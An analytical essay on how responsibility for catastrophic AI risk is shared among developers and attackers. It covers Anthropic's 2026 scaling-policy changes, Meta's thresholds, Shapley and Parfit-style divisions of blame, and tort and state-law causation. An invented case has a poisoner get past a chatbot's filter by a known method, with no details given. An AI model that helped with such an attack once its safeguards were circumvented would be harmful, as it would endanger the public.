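In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and gave a different reason for taking rivals into account, a collective-action problem in which everyone would be better off if all developers were careful but none wants to be careful alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

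The argument for keeping careful companies in the lead does not depend on attackers switching models. It could apply even to loss-of-control risks, because it is about which companies will lead the industry later. Its main weakness is that any developer can consider itself responsible. A careful company that takes the same risks as careless rivals to keep up with them also becomes less careful, which reduces the benefit of keeping it in the lead.

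Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it announced the change. It said that its tests had been too ambiguous to convince others that the risks were high, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company would find some of the stronger safeguards very hard to achieve. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers its highest security standard for model weights "currently not possible".

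Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For novel chemical and biological weapons, for example, the company plans to maintain at least its current level of protection whatever others do. Its recommendation for the industry is stricter and would probably require security close to RAND's second-highest standard, which GovAI describes as protection against theft by state-level adversaries.

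GovAI points out that Anthropic's new policy reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which it expects to be often. The old policy would then have kept the stronger safeguards in place, but the new one doesn't require them.

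An appendix to the policy contains three commitments about competitors. In two of them, "highly capable" describes a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has probably helped double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed while it has a significant lead |
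| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

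None of these commitments lets Anthropic lower a safeguard because a rival has a weaker one. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the commitments leave out the case he considers most likely: a strong competitor has worse safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead. He presumes that Anthropic would go ahead as long as it thought its own safeguards were sufficiently better. A single careless competitor could create this situation, because the commitment to match others applies only if all of them can show they have contained the risk.

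In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and the July version says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic could therefore pause in the case the appendix omits, but it hasn't promised to. If it goes ahead partly because rivals impose similar risks, it must explain that reasoning in its Risk Report.

### Was the old promise worth keeping?

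Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, doubts that promises to pause unilaterally were doing much good. According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic argues that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because admitting it could require very costly safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky also thinks that if Anthropic paused alone in the current political climate, it would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer that neither raced ahead, because he believes some companies just behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

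According to thezvi, the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He argues that nothing in the new policy automatically stops a release and that Anthropic itself decides whether its argument for safety is strong enough. He also worries that without a duty to pause, the company won't maintain the practical ability to pause.

GovAI was at first fairly negative about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause if it reached a threshold without adequate safeguards, but it became more positive. It reasoned that if Anthropic had kept the promise and reached such a threshold, pausing would have meant falling behind, and using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. GovAI preferred that Anthropic drop the promise and explain why, as it did, partly because GovAI had already doubted that the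 company would really pause. But it thinks Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. It also fears that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness, and argues that a company that blames a collective-action problem should push harder for regulation.

Anthropic gave up a promise about future safeguards, which the escape clause had already made conditional, without lowering any safeguard it already had. Karnofsky has a good case against promising a pause at a fixed threshold when the evidence is likely to be ambiguous. His case for the new starting point is weaker, because Anthropic could have rewritten the unworkable thresholds and still kept the stronger safeguards as the default, lowering them only after showing that a rival's conduct made them pointless.

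Later events in 2026 provide some evidence about whether companies will slow down alone. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, later suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said this was unrelated to any safety incident. Both companies were willing to lose some time to their rivals without a rule requiring it. But a delay of a few weeks is a weak test of Karnofsky's argument, because he was mainly concerned about safeguards that could take years to build.

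## Dividing a joint risk among several developers

If a developer can excuse its unguarded model by pointing to a rival's, the rival can do the same. Suppose three developers each offer an unguarded model. The yearly risk of a catastrophe would be 1% without these models and 5% with any one of them. The second and third models don't raise the risk further, because attackers need only one.

Each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, because withdrawing its model alone would change nothing. These reported risks sum to zero, even though the three models together add four percentage points to the risk. This is a case of overdetermination, in which each of several contributions would have been enough on its own to produce the harm. None of them passes the but-for test, under which something is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it.

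Marginal risks can also add up to more than the total. In the earlier pathogen example, our model adds 0.30 points to a group's chance of success if the group already has the rival's model, and the rival's model adds 0.25 points if the group already has ours. These marginal risks sum to 0.55 points, but the two models together add only 0.40.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post, gives a simpler example in which two people together save two lives, and neither would have saved anyone alone. The post argues that each should count two lives saved, not one. This is correct for someone deciding whether to act, since two people die if either person doesn't. But the two counts add up to four, so neither is a share of the two lives saved.

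### Meta's threshold

Meta's 2025 threshold for critical models, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, required that a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this was a but-for test. The first of the three unguarded models to come out would have met the threshold only until the second was released, and the other two would never have met it.

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, mostly drops the test. A model now reaches the high threshold if releasing it could "substantially contribute to" a threat scenario, which means being a material factor in the outcome. Each of the three models could be a material factor even though the other two exist. The older phrase, "uniquely enable", remains in one of the two ways to reach the critical threshold, for risks that Meta cannot mitigate in the planned release. Meta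 now defines the phrase as being "an essential controlling factor" and omits the sentence about what would happen if the model didn't exist.

Meta's new version also covers more models. The 2025 version applied only to models that exceeded the most advanced ones, so it might not have covered a model that matched a dangerous rival. The new one includes any model likely to be at least as advanced as one that Meta has already judged capable of a substantial contribution.

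The new rules still leave some doubt about the baseline. Meta considers only outcomes that nobody could currently bring about without general-purpose AI, which suggests that the baseline excludes such AI. But it defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". If Meta ran such a study on one of the three unguarded models and let the control group use the other two, it would find no uplift. Its tests of a model's own abilities don't have this problem, because the results don't depend on what rival models can do. For example, Meta checks whether a model can solve 75% of simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten tries at each.

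More models can therefore reach Meta's thresholds than before, but the consequences are milder. In 2025, Meta's policy was to stop developing a critical-risk model and not to release a high-risk one. Meta now permits further development in the first case and release in the second if it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

### Is one developer's part only a few times smaller than the total?

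There are three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts. The forum post that compared AI developers to badly secured biology laboratories also argued from this number that one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. If the total is an unacceptable risk of human extinction, dividing it by three or even ten probably doesn't make it acceptable.

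A simple model can test this estimate. Suppose that each of *n* developers has the same independent chance, *p*, of causing a catastrophe. Then:

total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

marginal risk of one developer = *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The second formula is the chance that this developer causes a catastrophe and nobody else does.

| Developers | Chance for each | Total risk | Marginal risk of one | Total divided by marginal |
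|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1% | 2.97% | 0.98% | 3.0 |
| Three | 10% | 27.1% | 8.1% | 3.3 |
| Three | 80% | 99.2% | 3.2% | 31 |
| Ten | 1% | 9.6% | 0.91% | 10.5 |
| Ten | 10% | 65.1% | 3.9% | 16.8 |

The estimate is close when each developer's risk is low but far off when that risk is very high, as in the earlier example of three developers at 80% each.

The commenter who gave that example disputed the estimate with a slightly different model. Here the 80% is each developer's chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and each such AI has a 10% chance of being aligned well enough that it won't. The first AI built decides the outcome, because a well-aligned one would prevent dangerous ones from following. The total risk is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three, so the third adds only 2.9 points, far less than a third of the total.

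The post's author accepted the correction and added a footnote about overdetermination, but suggested that a risk this high changes the problem. A developer facing an 80% chance of extinction has a selfish reason not to go ahead even if it is alone, so the developers mainly need to coordinate. The commenter agreed that the calculation left out coordination, and that with more parties, one is more likely to break an agreement.

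The footnote also mentions correlation between developers' risks, which seems the more serious difficulty because it matters even when risks are low. Suppose the only danger is a 10% chance of a shared flaw that would make every developer's model cause a catastrophe. The total risk is 10% however many developers there are, and with two or more, each developer's marginal risk is zero. This matches the result for the three unguarded models, though here no attacker chooses among them. A current baseline could therefore hide a loss-of-control risk as completely as it hides misuse. If each developer's 10% came in roughly equal parts from a shared flaw and from its own separate mistakes, the total risk from three developers would be about 19%, and the third would add about 4.5 points.

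On the other hand, the author thought an extra developer might intensify competition and so encourage everyone to take more risk. That would make the extra developer's marginal risk larger than the formula suggests.

A developer's marginal risk can also be negative. Another participant objected that people at AI companies believe they are improving the odds, so they don't rely on their contribution to the danger being small. In the first commenter's model, if the third developer had a 50% chance of aligning its AI instead of 10%, its entry would reduce the total risk from 86.4% to about 76%. This assumes that the third developer is safer and doesn't speed up the others, and its rivals could dispute both assumptions. The author replied that the post was about making marginal risk an official standard and wasn't an attack on anyone's personal reasons for working in the field.

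### Ways to divide the total

A marginal figure measures how much one developer's decision would change the risk. Dividing all four points among the three developers requires a different rule. The best known is the Shapley value, which assigns each developer the average amount it adds to the risk across all the orders in which the three could have arrived.

Three developers can be ordered in six ways. If they have identical unguarded models, the first developer in each order adds four points to the risk and the others add nothing. Each developer comes first in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 6, or about 1.33 points. Shapley values always add up to the total, which here is four points.

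Dividing the total equally also gives identical developers 1.33 points each, so distinguishing the two rules requires a less symmetrical case. Suppose developer C improves its safeguards, and its model alone would now raise the risk only to 2%. A's and B's models would each still raise it to 5%. C has 60% of the users, and A and B have 20% each.

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
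| Marginal risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | What would change if this developer alone withdrew its model? |
| Equal shares | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4 | What is each developer's part if nobody looks at differences? |
| Market shares | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 4 | What is its part if every user counts the same? |
| Shapley value | 1.83 | 1.83 | 0.33 | 4 | How much does it add on average, if any order of arrival is equally likely? |

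Dividing by market share gives the most careful developer the largest part of the risk. That method would make more sense for accidents that are equally likely with every user, but the number of ordinary customers is a poor measure of how much a model helps attackers. Unlike equal shares, the Shapley value gives C credit for its safeguards, even though they haven't yet reduced the total risk. That seems reasonable, because the total would fall to 2% if A and B adopted the same safeguards.

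Epidemiologists use another measure, the attributable fraction, which is the proportion of cases that would disappear if people were no longer exposed to some cause:

attributable fraction = (risk with the exposure − risk without it) ÷ risk with the exposure

The attributable fraction for all three models together is (5 − 1) ÷ 5, or 80%. For any one of them, it is zero, because the other two would still be available. Like marginal risk, the attributable fraction measures how much the risk would fall if a cause were removed, so the fractions for separate causes don't have to add up to the fraction for all of them. With three independent developers at 10% each, every developer's fraction is about 30%. These fractions add up to about 90%, although the whole risk comes from the three developers. The measure is most useful to a government considering a rule that binds every developer. In the example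 with the unguarded models, such a rule could remove 80% of the risk.

The main objection to the Shapley value is that it depends on who counts as a party. If one of the three original developers split into two companies, each with its own unguarded model, the danger would be the same, but there would be four parties with one point each. The two new companies would have two points in total, up from the original developer's 1.33, and each rival's share would fall from 1.33 to one.

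Including the attackers makes an even bigger difference. If we count them as a single fourth party, without whom there would be no catastrophe, their share is four of the full five percentage points and each developer's is 0.33, a quarter of its earlier figure. An analyst could therefore make the developers' share look large or small just by deciding whether to include the attackers.

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that any division requires a list of parties, and that this rule at least treats everyone on the list consistently. Parties that contribute equally get equal values, a party that never adds anything gets zero, and the values add up to the total risk. The reply is fair, but it only helps readers who can see the list. The value also isn't a guide to what a developer should do, because the total risk would not fall by C's 0.33 points if C withdrew its model, or by A's 1.83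 if A did.

### Can a developer do wrong without adding risk?

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. In his main example, two people shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person's act leaves him worse off than he would otherwise have been, even though the two acts together kill him.

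This argument requires a way to decide who belongs to the group. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004), Parfit looked for the smallest set of acts such that the harm would not have occurred if nobody had performed any of them. For the unguarded models, that set contains all three releases. A fourth developer whose model gave attackers no help would be outside it, because the added risk would disappear if the other three withdrew. By Parfit's argument, each of the three developers acted wrongly, even if none of them made the world more dangerous by itself.

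The obvious objection is that an act can't be wrong because of effects it didn't have. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes the difficulty for consequentialism, the view that results determine whether acts are right. Some acts seem wrong because the results are bad when enough people do them, but under consequentialism, an act is wrong only if it makes a difference itself.

Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, withdrew his earlier argument. He now thought he could explain such cases by looking at each act separately, provided he judged people by what they had reason to believe. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had every reason to think he was ending a life, which is enough to make his act wrong. If they had agreed to shoot together, each did wrong when he agreed, because he made the other's shot more likely.

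In the hardest version, there is no agreement and each person expects the other to act. Parfit argued that holding back is still the right choice if the person loses nothing by it and there is the slightest chance that enough others will hold back too, because it might make things better and can't make them worse. If a developer in the three-model case thinks there is a 10% chance that both rivals will keep their models off the market, releasing its own adds an expected 0.4 points of risk. Its marginal risk is zero only if it is certain that at least one rival will release.

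Developers would say that holding back has a downside. Parfit noted that even a small downside changes the problem, because a person who holds back alone then makes the outcome slightly worse. Karnofsky's case against pausing alone has this form. A developer would then have to weigh the downside against the chance that others would also hold back, and on Parfit's later view it might be right to release.

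Petersson keeps part of Parfit's 1984 argument by suggesting that an act belongs to the harmful set because the act itself tends to cause the harm, and that this tendency can make it wrong even when another cause would have produced the same result. An unguarded model that can help attackers has this tendency no matter how many rivals exist. Petersson argues only that someone can accept Parfit's original conclusion without believing that merely belonging to a group makes a person guilty; he doesn't claim that the conclusion was correct.

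This is a plausible reply to the objection about missing effects, but it doesn't show how much responsibility each member has. In *Parfit and Moral Mathematics* (1987), Shrader-Frechette criticised Parfit for presupposing an easy, practical way to get from the total effects of a set of acts to responsibility for each one. Parfit had rejected the most obvious method, assigning everyone a share of the total, in 1984. In 1988 he added that such shares are acceptable only when an act's marginal effect equals the average effect. If three developers each pose a 1% risk, the two are almost equal, with a marginal effect of 0.98 percentage points and an average of 0.99. If each poses an 80% risk, the marginal effect is only 3.2 points, while the average is 33.

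He also warned against assuming a fixed amount of blame to share out. Two people who murder someone together don't each deserve half the blame of a single murderer. By the same reasoning, a developer assigned a third of the risk could deserve much more than a third of the blame it would deserve for creating the whole risk alone.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, two computer scientists, measure responsibility by how close someone came to making the difference. They find the smallest number of other things, *N*, that would have to change before the outcome depended on this person's act:

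degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*N* + 1)

If a candidate wins an election 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of those six voters has a degree of 1. Someone whose act was not a cause has a degree of 0.

With the three unguarded models, two developers would have to withdraw before the risk depended on the third, so each has a degree of 1/3 for the rise to 5%. In Williams and colleagues' asbestos example, a worker was exposed at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. The outcome depends on one mine only if exactly one of the other four exposed the worker, so three would have to change, and each mine has a degree of 1/4. The but-for test would give every mine and developer a zero.

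These degrees need not add up to 1, as shares would. The three developers' degrees do, but those of the six winning voters add up to 6. The main objection is that the degrees depend only on the number of changes. A lone voter in a 1–0 election and a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election both have a degree of 1, though many people would say that the responsibility is more spread out in the larger election. Chockler and Halpern accept this and say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They mention work on a version that uses the Shapley value. If the 99 opposing votes are fixed, the Shapley value would give each of the 100 winning voters 1/100.

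They also reply that contributions can be weighted differently. In their example, one person leaves 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another leaves 100 pounds, and the porch collapses. They say that both people have a degree of 1/2, and that weighting by pounds would put more responsibility on the first. The example doesn't quite work, because their porch can hold 999 pounds. Removing either load would have saved it, so both people should have a degree of 1 by their own definition. If either load alone would have broken the porch, the weighted degrees are 0.9 and 0.1, as they intended. But choosing the weights brings back an earlier problem. If an analyst weighted the three unguarded models by number of users, the results would be the models' market shares.

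Some evidence suggests that people judge responsibility in roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on how people assign responsibility to members of a group. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted participants' answers better than either a simple but-for model or a model based on how far each person's performance was from the correct result. This shows that the measure matches common intuitions, which could be mistaken.

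Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone believed before acting. They define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility across the situations the person considered possible. For example, suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, only one rifle has live bullets, and each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the live one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

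The same calculation works for a developer about to release an unguarded model. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that both rivals will release theirs, a 30% chance that one will and a 20% chance that neither will. Its degree of responsibility would be 1/3, 1/2 or 1 respectively, so its degree of blame, the average weighted by those probabilities, is about 0.52. If it were certain that both rivals would release their models, its degree of blame would fall to 0.33. A developer could therefore lower its own blame by expecting its rivals to release. Chockler and Halpern's framework can limit this by using what someone should have believed instead of what they did believe, but an outsider would then have to judge what the developer could reasonably have known about its rivals' plans.

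## Responsibility when someone else commits the harm

Dividing a risk among developers mostly leaves out the attacker, whom most people would blame first. A developer can argue that when a malicious user plans and carries out an attack, the company whose model helped deserves little or no blame. Assessing that argument requires separating three claims: that the developer caused the harm, that it made the harm more likely, and that it is accountable for the harm.

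A developer can make a catastrophe more likely, help cause one, be to blame for it, or be legally liable for it, and any of these can be true without the others. In the ten-group example, releasing the guarded model raised the expected number of catastrophes a year from 0.010 to 0.012. If a group that never touched the model then causes a catastrophe, the developer made a catastrophe more likely but didn't cause this one. A shop that sells a kitchen knife to a murderer helps cause a death, but few people would blame the shop if the customer didn't seem suspicious. An employer may have to pay for harm that an employee does at work even if the employer did nothing wrong.

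A risk estimate is about the second claim. After a disaster, courts and critics mostly argue about the other two.

### Does a free act transfer responsibility?

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally breaks the causal link between the first person's act and the harm. If someone leaves a ladder outside a house and a burglar climbs it, the burglar caused the theft.

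In *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981), Alan Gewirth defended a moral version, which he called the principle of the intervening action. In his example, terrorists threaten to attack a city with nuclear weapons unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth holds that if Abrams refuses and the terrorists attack, they, not Abrams, are morally responsible for the deaths because they acted knowingly and intentionally.

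A developer could apply the same reasoning to its model, arguing that the attacker knew what he was doing and could have chosen otherwise, so the attack was his act and the developer only gave him an opportunity. Supporters can add that without a rule like this, nobody could safely sell fertiliser, vans or chemistry textbooks.

Gewirth's example is a weaker defense for a supplier than it seems, because Abrams gives the terrorists nothing and could stop them only by doing something terrible. A developer supplies part of the means and can often prevent the harm with moderate sacrifice. Hart and Honoré also treated giving someone an opportunity to do harm as a ground of liability separate from causing it, so someone who accepts their view of causation can still hold the developer responsible.

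Michael Zimmerman's *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985) examines whether a later agent's involvement reduces an earlier agent's responsibility. One way to test this is to compare two cases that differ only in whether a later agent is involved. Suppose a laboratory leaves a toxin in an unlocked shed. In one case, stray animals will probably carry it into the water supply, and in the other, a malicious neighbour will probably put it there. The probability of contamination, the number of deaths and the price of a padlock are the same in both.

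If the laboratory is equally to blame in both versions, the neighbour's free choice adds a second guilty party without reducing the laboratory's responsibility. Anyone who thinks the laboratory is less to blame in the second version has to explain why, since it knew as much and could have prevented the same deaths just as easily. As Parfit pointed out, blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided, so the neighbour can be fully to blame as a murderer without making the laboratory any less to blame.

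A defender of the principle can reply that people are entitled to assume that others will obey the law. This reply is strong for the knife shop, which has no reason to suspect a particular customer. It is much weaker for a developer that has built a classifier to block requests about biological weapons, because that developer evidently expects some users to make such requests.

The argument about a supplier's responsibility depends on how foreseeable the harm was and how easily the supplier could have prevented it. A fertiliser company can't see what a buyer does with a bag, but a company that sells access to a model processes every request and can refuse one or close the account. If it publishes the weights instead, it has little more control over later users than the fertiliser company has over its buyers.

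This could give developers a bad incentive to give up control, because they would then seem less responsible for whatever followed. It is probably best to judge a decision to give up control by what the developer could foresee at the time.

### The legal tests

Most claims for compensation after an attack would come under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which in the United States is mainly state law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* is a convenient summary of it by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow the Restatement but don't have to.

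An invented case makes the tests easier to compare. A man with a biology degree decides to poison commuters. A company's chatbot refuses to help, but he gets past its filter with a method that researchers had reported to the company two months earlier. The chatbot corrects serious mistakes in his work, and he kills or seriously injures 120 people. A rival's chatbot would have given him the same help.

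The first test is but-for causation, which section 26 of the Restatement adopts as the ordinary test of factual cause. A victim normally has to show a probability above 50% that the company's conduct meets this test, so the size of the uplift matters legally. In the ten-group example, the model's help raised a group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. Of every five groups that succeeded with help, one would have succeeded anyway. Without other evidence, the probability that a given success depended on the model's help, called the attributable fraction, is therefore 80%.

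If the help had raised the chance only to 0.15%, the fraction would be 33%. The fraction reaches the 50% line only when the help doubles the chance of success, so every victim could lose their case even though a third of the successful attacks would have failed without the model. The company can also argue that the poisoner would have used the rival's chatbot instead.

The substantial-factor test is an older way to handle such difficulties. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a court asked whether the conduct was a substantial factor in bringing about the harm, and many American courts still do. The test helps when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* dropped the phrase because it had caused confusion. Its section 27 instead treats each of several acts as a cause if each would have been enough by itself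 to cause the harm.

Neither version makes the rival's chatbot a cause of the poisoning, because the poisoner didn't use it. The company whose chatbot he did use normally can't escape responsibility by showing that he could have used the rival's instead, just as a gunman can't excuse himself by showing that someone else was waiting to shoot the same victim. The victims would still have to prove that its chatbot's advice mattered.

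The third test is whether the crime itself ends the earlier actor's liability. Courts have often treated a deliberate crime as a superseding cause, which ends the liability of anyone who acted carelessly earlier. But under section 34 of the third Restatement, the earlier actor remains liable for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. One reason to repair a filter against dangerous biology requests is to prevent mass poisoning, so a poisoning is among the risks that make it wrongful to leave the filter broken. A poisoning would not be among the relevant risks if the company's only fault were careless storage of customers' payment details.

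The last test is whether the company was negligent in enabling the crime. Under Section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with or permits someone else's misconduct. The legal scholar Robert Rabin called such wrongs "enabling torts" in a 1999 article with that title. A court would weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of preventing it, and the two months' warning would matter a good deal. But it could also reject the claim at the outset by holding that the company owed no duty of care to strangers whom its customer might hurt.

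In 1993, terrorists set off a van bomb in the public car park under the World Trade Center, killing six people. The owner, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, sued companies that made the fertiliser products used for the bomb. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the claim, finding that the manufacturers had no duty to guard against such misuse and that the terrorists' acts were a superseding cause.

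Victims of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing sued the Port Authority. In 1985, its own security planners had warned that someone could leave a vehicle containing a time bomb in the car park and had recommended closing it to the public, but the Port Authority kept it open. In 2005, a jury found the Port Authority 68% at fault and the terrorists 32%. New York's highest court overturned the result in 2011, but only because it held that the Port Authority had governmental immunity for its security decisions. A private AI company couldn't rely on that immunity.

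Both lawsuits arose from the same crime, so the criminals' free choice can't explain why the jury blamed the owner when the appeals court had excused the manufacturers. The owner had a specific warning and controlled the entrance to the car park. The manufacturers had no such warning or control. A developer that sells access to a model resembles the manufacturers because it supplies part of the means, but it also resembles the owner because it can monitor users and refuse them. It is uncertain which comparison a court would prefer. A developer that publishes a model's weights is closer to the manufacturers.

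### The asbestos mines

In the example of the five asbestos mines, exposure at any two was enough to cause the worker's mesothelioma. Four of the five would have had to take precautions to save him, so each mine can truthfully say that its own precautions alone would have made no difference. Williams and colleagues say that courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every mine liable, though they name no case and don't offer a full legal analysis.

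The third Restatement of Torts supports treating each mine as a cause of the harm. Its commentary describes three people who carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a drop. The force of any two is enough to push it over, and each of the three counts as a cause. The same reasoning applies to the mines, because the dust from any two of them was enough to cause the harm.

The best-known asbestos decision, *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), reaches a similar result for a different reason. Several workers developed mesothelioma after more than one employer negligently exposed them to asbestos. Doctors couldn't determine which employer's dust had caused the disease, so no worker could prove a case against any one employer under the but-for test. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that each employer's material increase of the risk was enough to make it liable.

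In the mines example, everyone knows that no single mine made the difference, whereas in *Fairchild* one employer's dust might have been the only cause, and nobody knew whether it was. The decision lets a victim win without proof that a particular employer made the difference. It doesn't directly cover a case in which the employer can prove that it did not make the difference.

Two British decisions after *Fairchild* bear more directly on the dispute about marginal risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords limited each employer's payment to its share of the risk, but within months Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma, so that a victim could recover full damages from any one liable employer. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), asbestos at a factory had raised a worker's risk by only 18% above the background level from ordinary air. The company was still liable, although the attributable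 fraction, and so the chance that the factory's dust made the difference, was about 15% (18 ÷ 118).

Courts probably won't apply the *Fairchild* rule to AI, at least not soon. If they did, a developer whose release raised the risk of a catastrophe by 20%, like each one in the drift example, would have reason to worry. British judges have limited the rule to a narrow class of cases in which science can't identify the source of the harm. California has a similar rule for asbestos cancers, from *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), which lets a victim win by proving that a product was a substantial factor in contributing to the risk of the disease.

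The analogy with AI developers fails in several ways. Dust from all five mines entered the worker's lungs, but an attacker with access to five chatbots may use only one, so the other four would have contributed nothing. Developers also keep records of conversations, which often let investigators identify the model that helped. Investigators are more likely to face the uncertainty in *Fairchild* if the attacker ran published or stolen weights on his own computer.

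The mines also harmed the worker directly, not through a criminal. Employers have a long-established duty to protect their employees, but a developer's duty to people its customers harm is much less settled. And the example assumes that every mine was careless, whereas a developer with good safeguards may have done nothing wrong.

The analogy works best when an attacker combines help from several poorly guarded models and any two of them would have been enough. Each developer could then say that its own safeguards would have made no difference, but a court following the Restatement would have good reason to reject that excuse.

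### Causal wording in three state laws

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined a catastrophe as devastation that an AI model directly caused and that "wouldn't have occurred without" the model, which is a but-for test. Kasirzadeh criticised this definition for counting only direct causes. A strict reading of "directly" could exclude any attack that a person carries out, even though the policy was meant to cover misuse. Kasirzadeh adds that a definition based on one model could miss a group of models that are each below the threshold but exceed it together.

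Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois chose broader wording. Under California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a large loss from a single incident. The loss has to be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

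- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York adopted the same definition by amendment. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with different wording, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes. She signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, repealed and replaced the original article, effective January 1, 2027.

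The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the act the same starting date, January 1, 2027, although large developers' duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later.

In *RTFB the RAISE Act*, thezvi quotes the original New York bill's rule for harm by an "intervening human actor". Such harm counted as the result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them, and reasonable changes to design, security or safety procedures could have prevented or reduced the harm.

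| Law | Causal wording | Rule about another person's act | The poisoning of 120 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Materially contribute" | None in the definition | Within the definition if the risk was foreseeable and material |
| New York, June 2025 bill | "Caused or materially enabled" | Counts only if the three conditions hold | Probably covered, but "probable consequence" is open to dispute |
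| New York, as amended | "Materially contribute" | None in the definition; a large developer may argue that someone else is responsible | Same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | "Materially contribute" | None in the definition | Same as California |

Under the three current definitions, the risk still counts as the developer's even though the poisoner commits the crime. The part about weapons matters only if someone releases one, so the lawmakers must have expected a human attacker. The developer's best argument would be that it didn't "materially contribute", which isn't defined. A court could compare the phrase with the substantial-factor test, or give some weight to the fact that the rival's chatbot would have helped just as much.

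All three laws exclude the risk from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, so the exclusion compares the chatbot's output with what is available without such models. If the chatbot had only repeated a textbook, the company could rely on the exclusion. The company can't rely on the rival's chatbot, because that is also a foundation model. It would also struggle to show that a textbook contained corrections to this man's particular mistakes. The other two exclusions, for lawful federal activity and for harm from a combination of software to which the model didn't materially contribute, don't help the company here.

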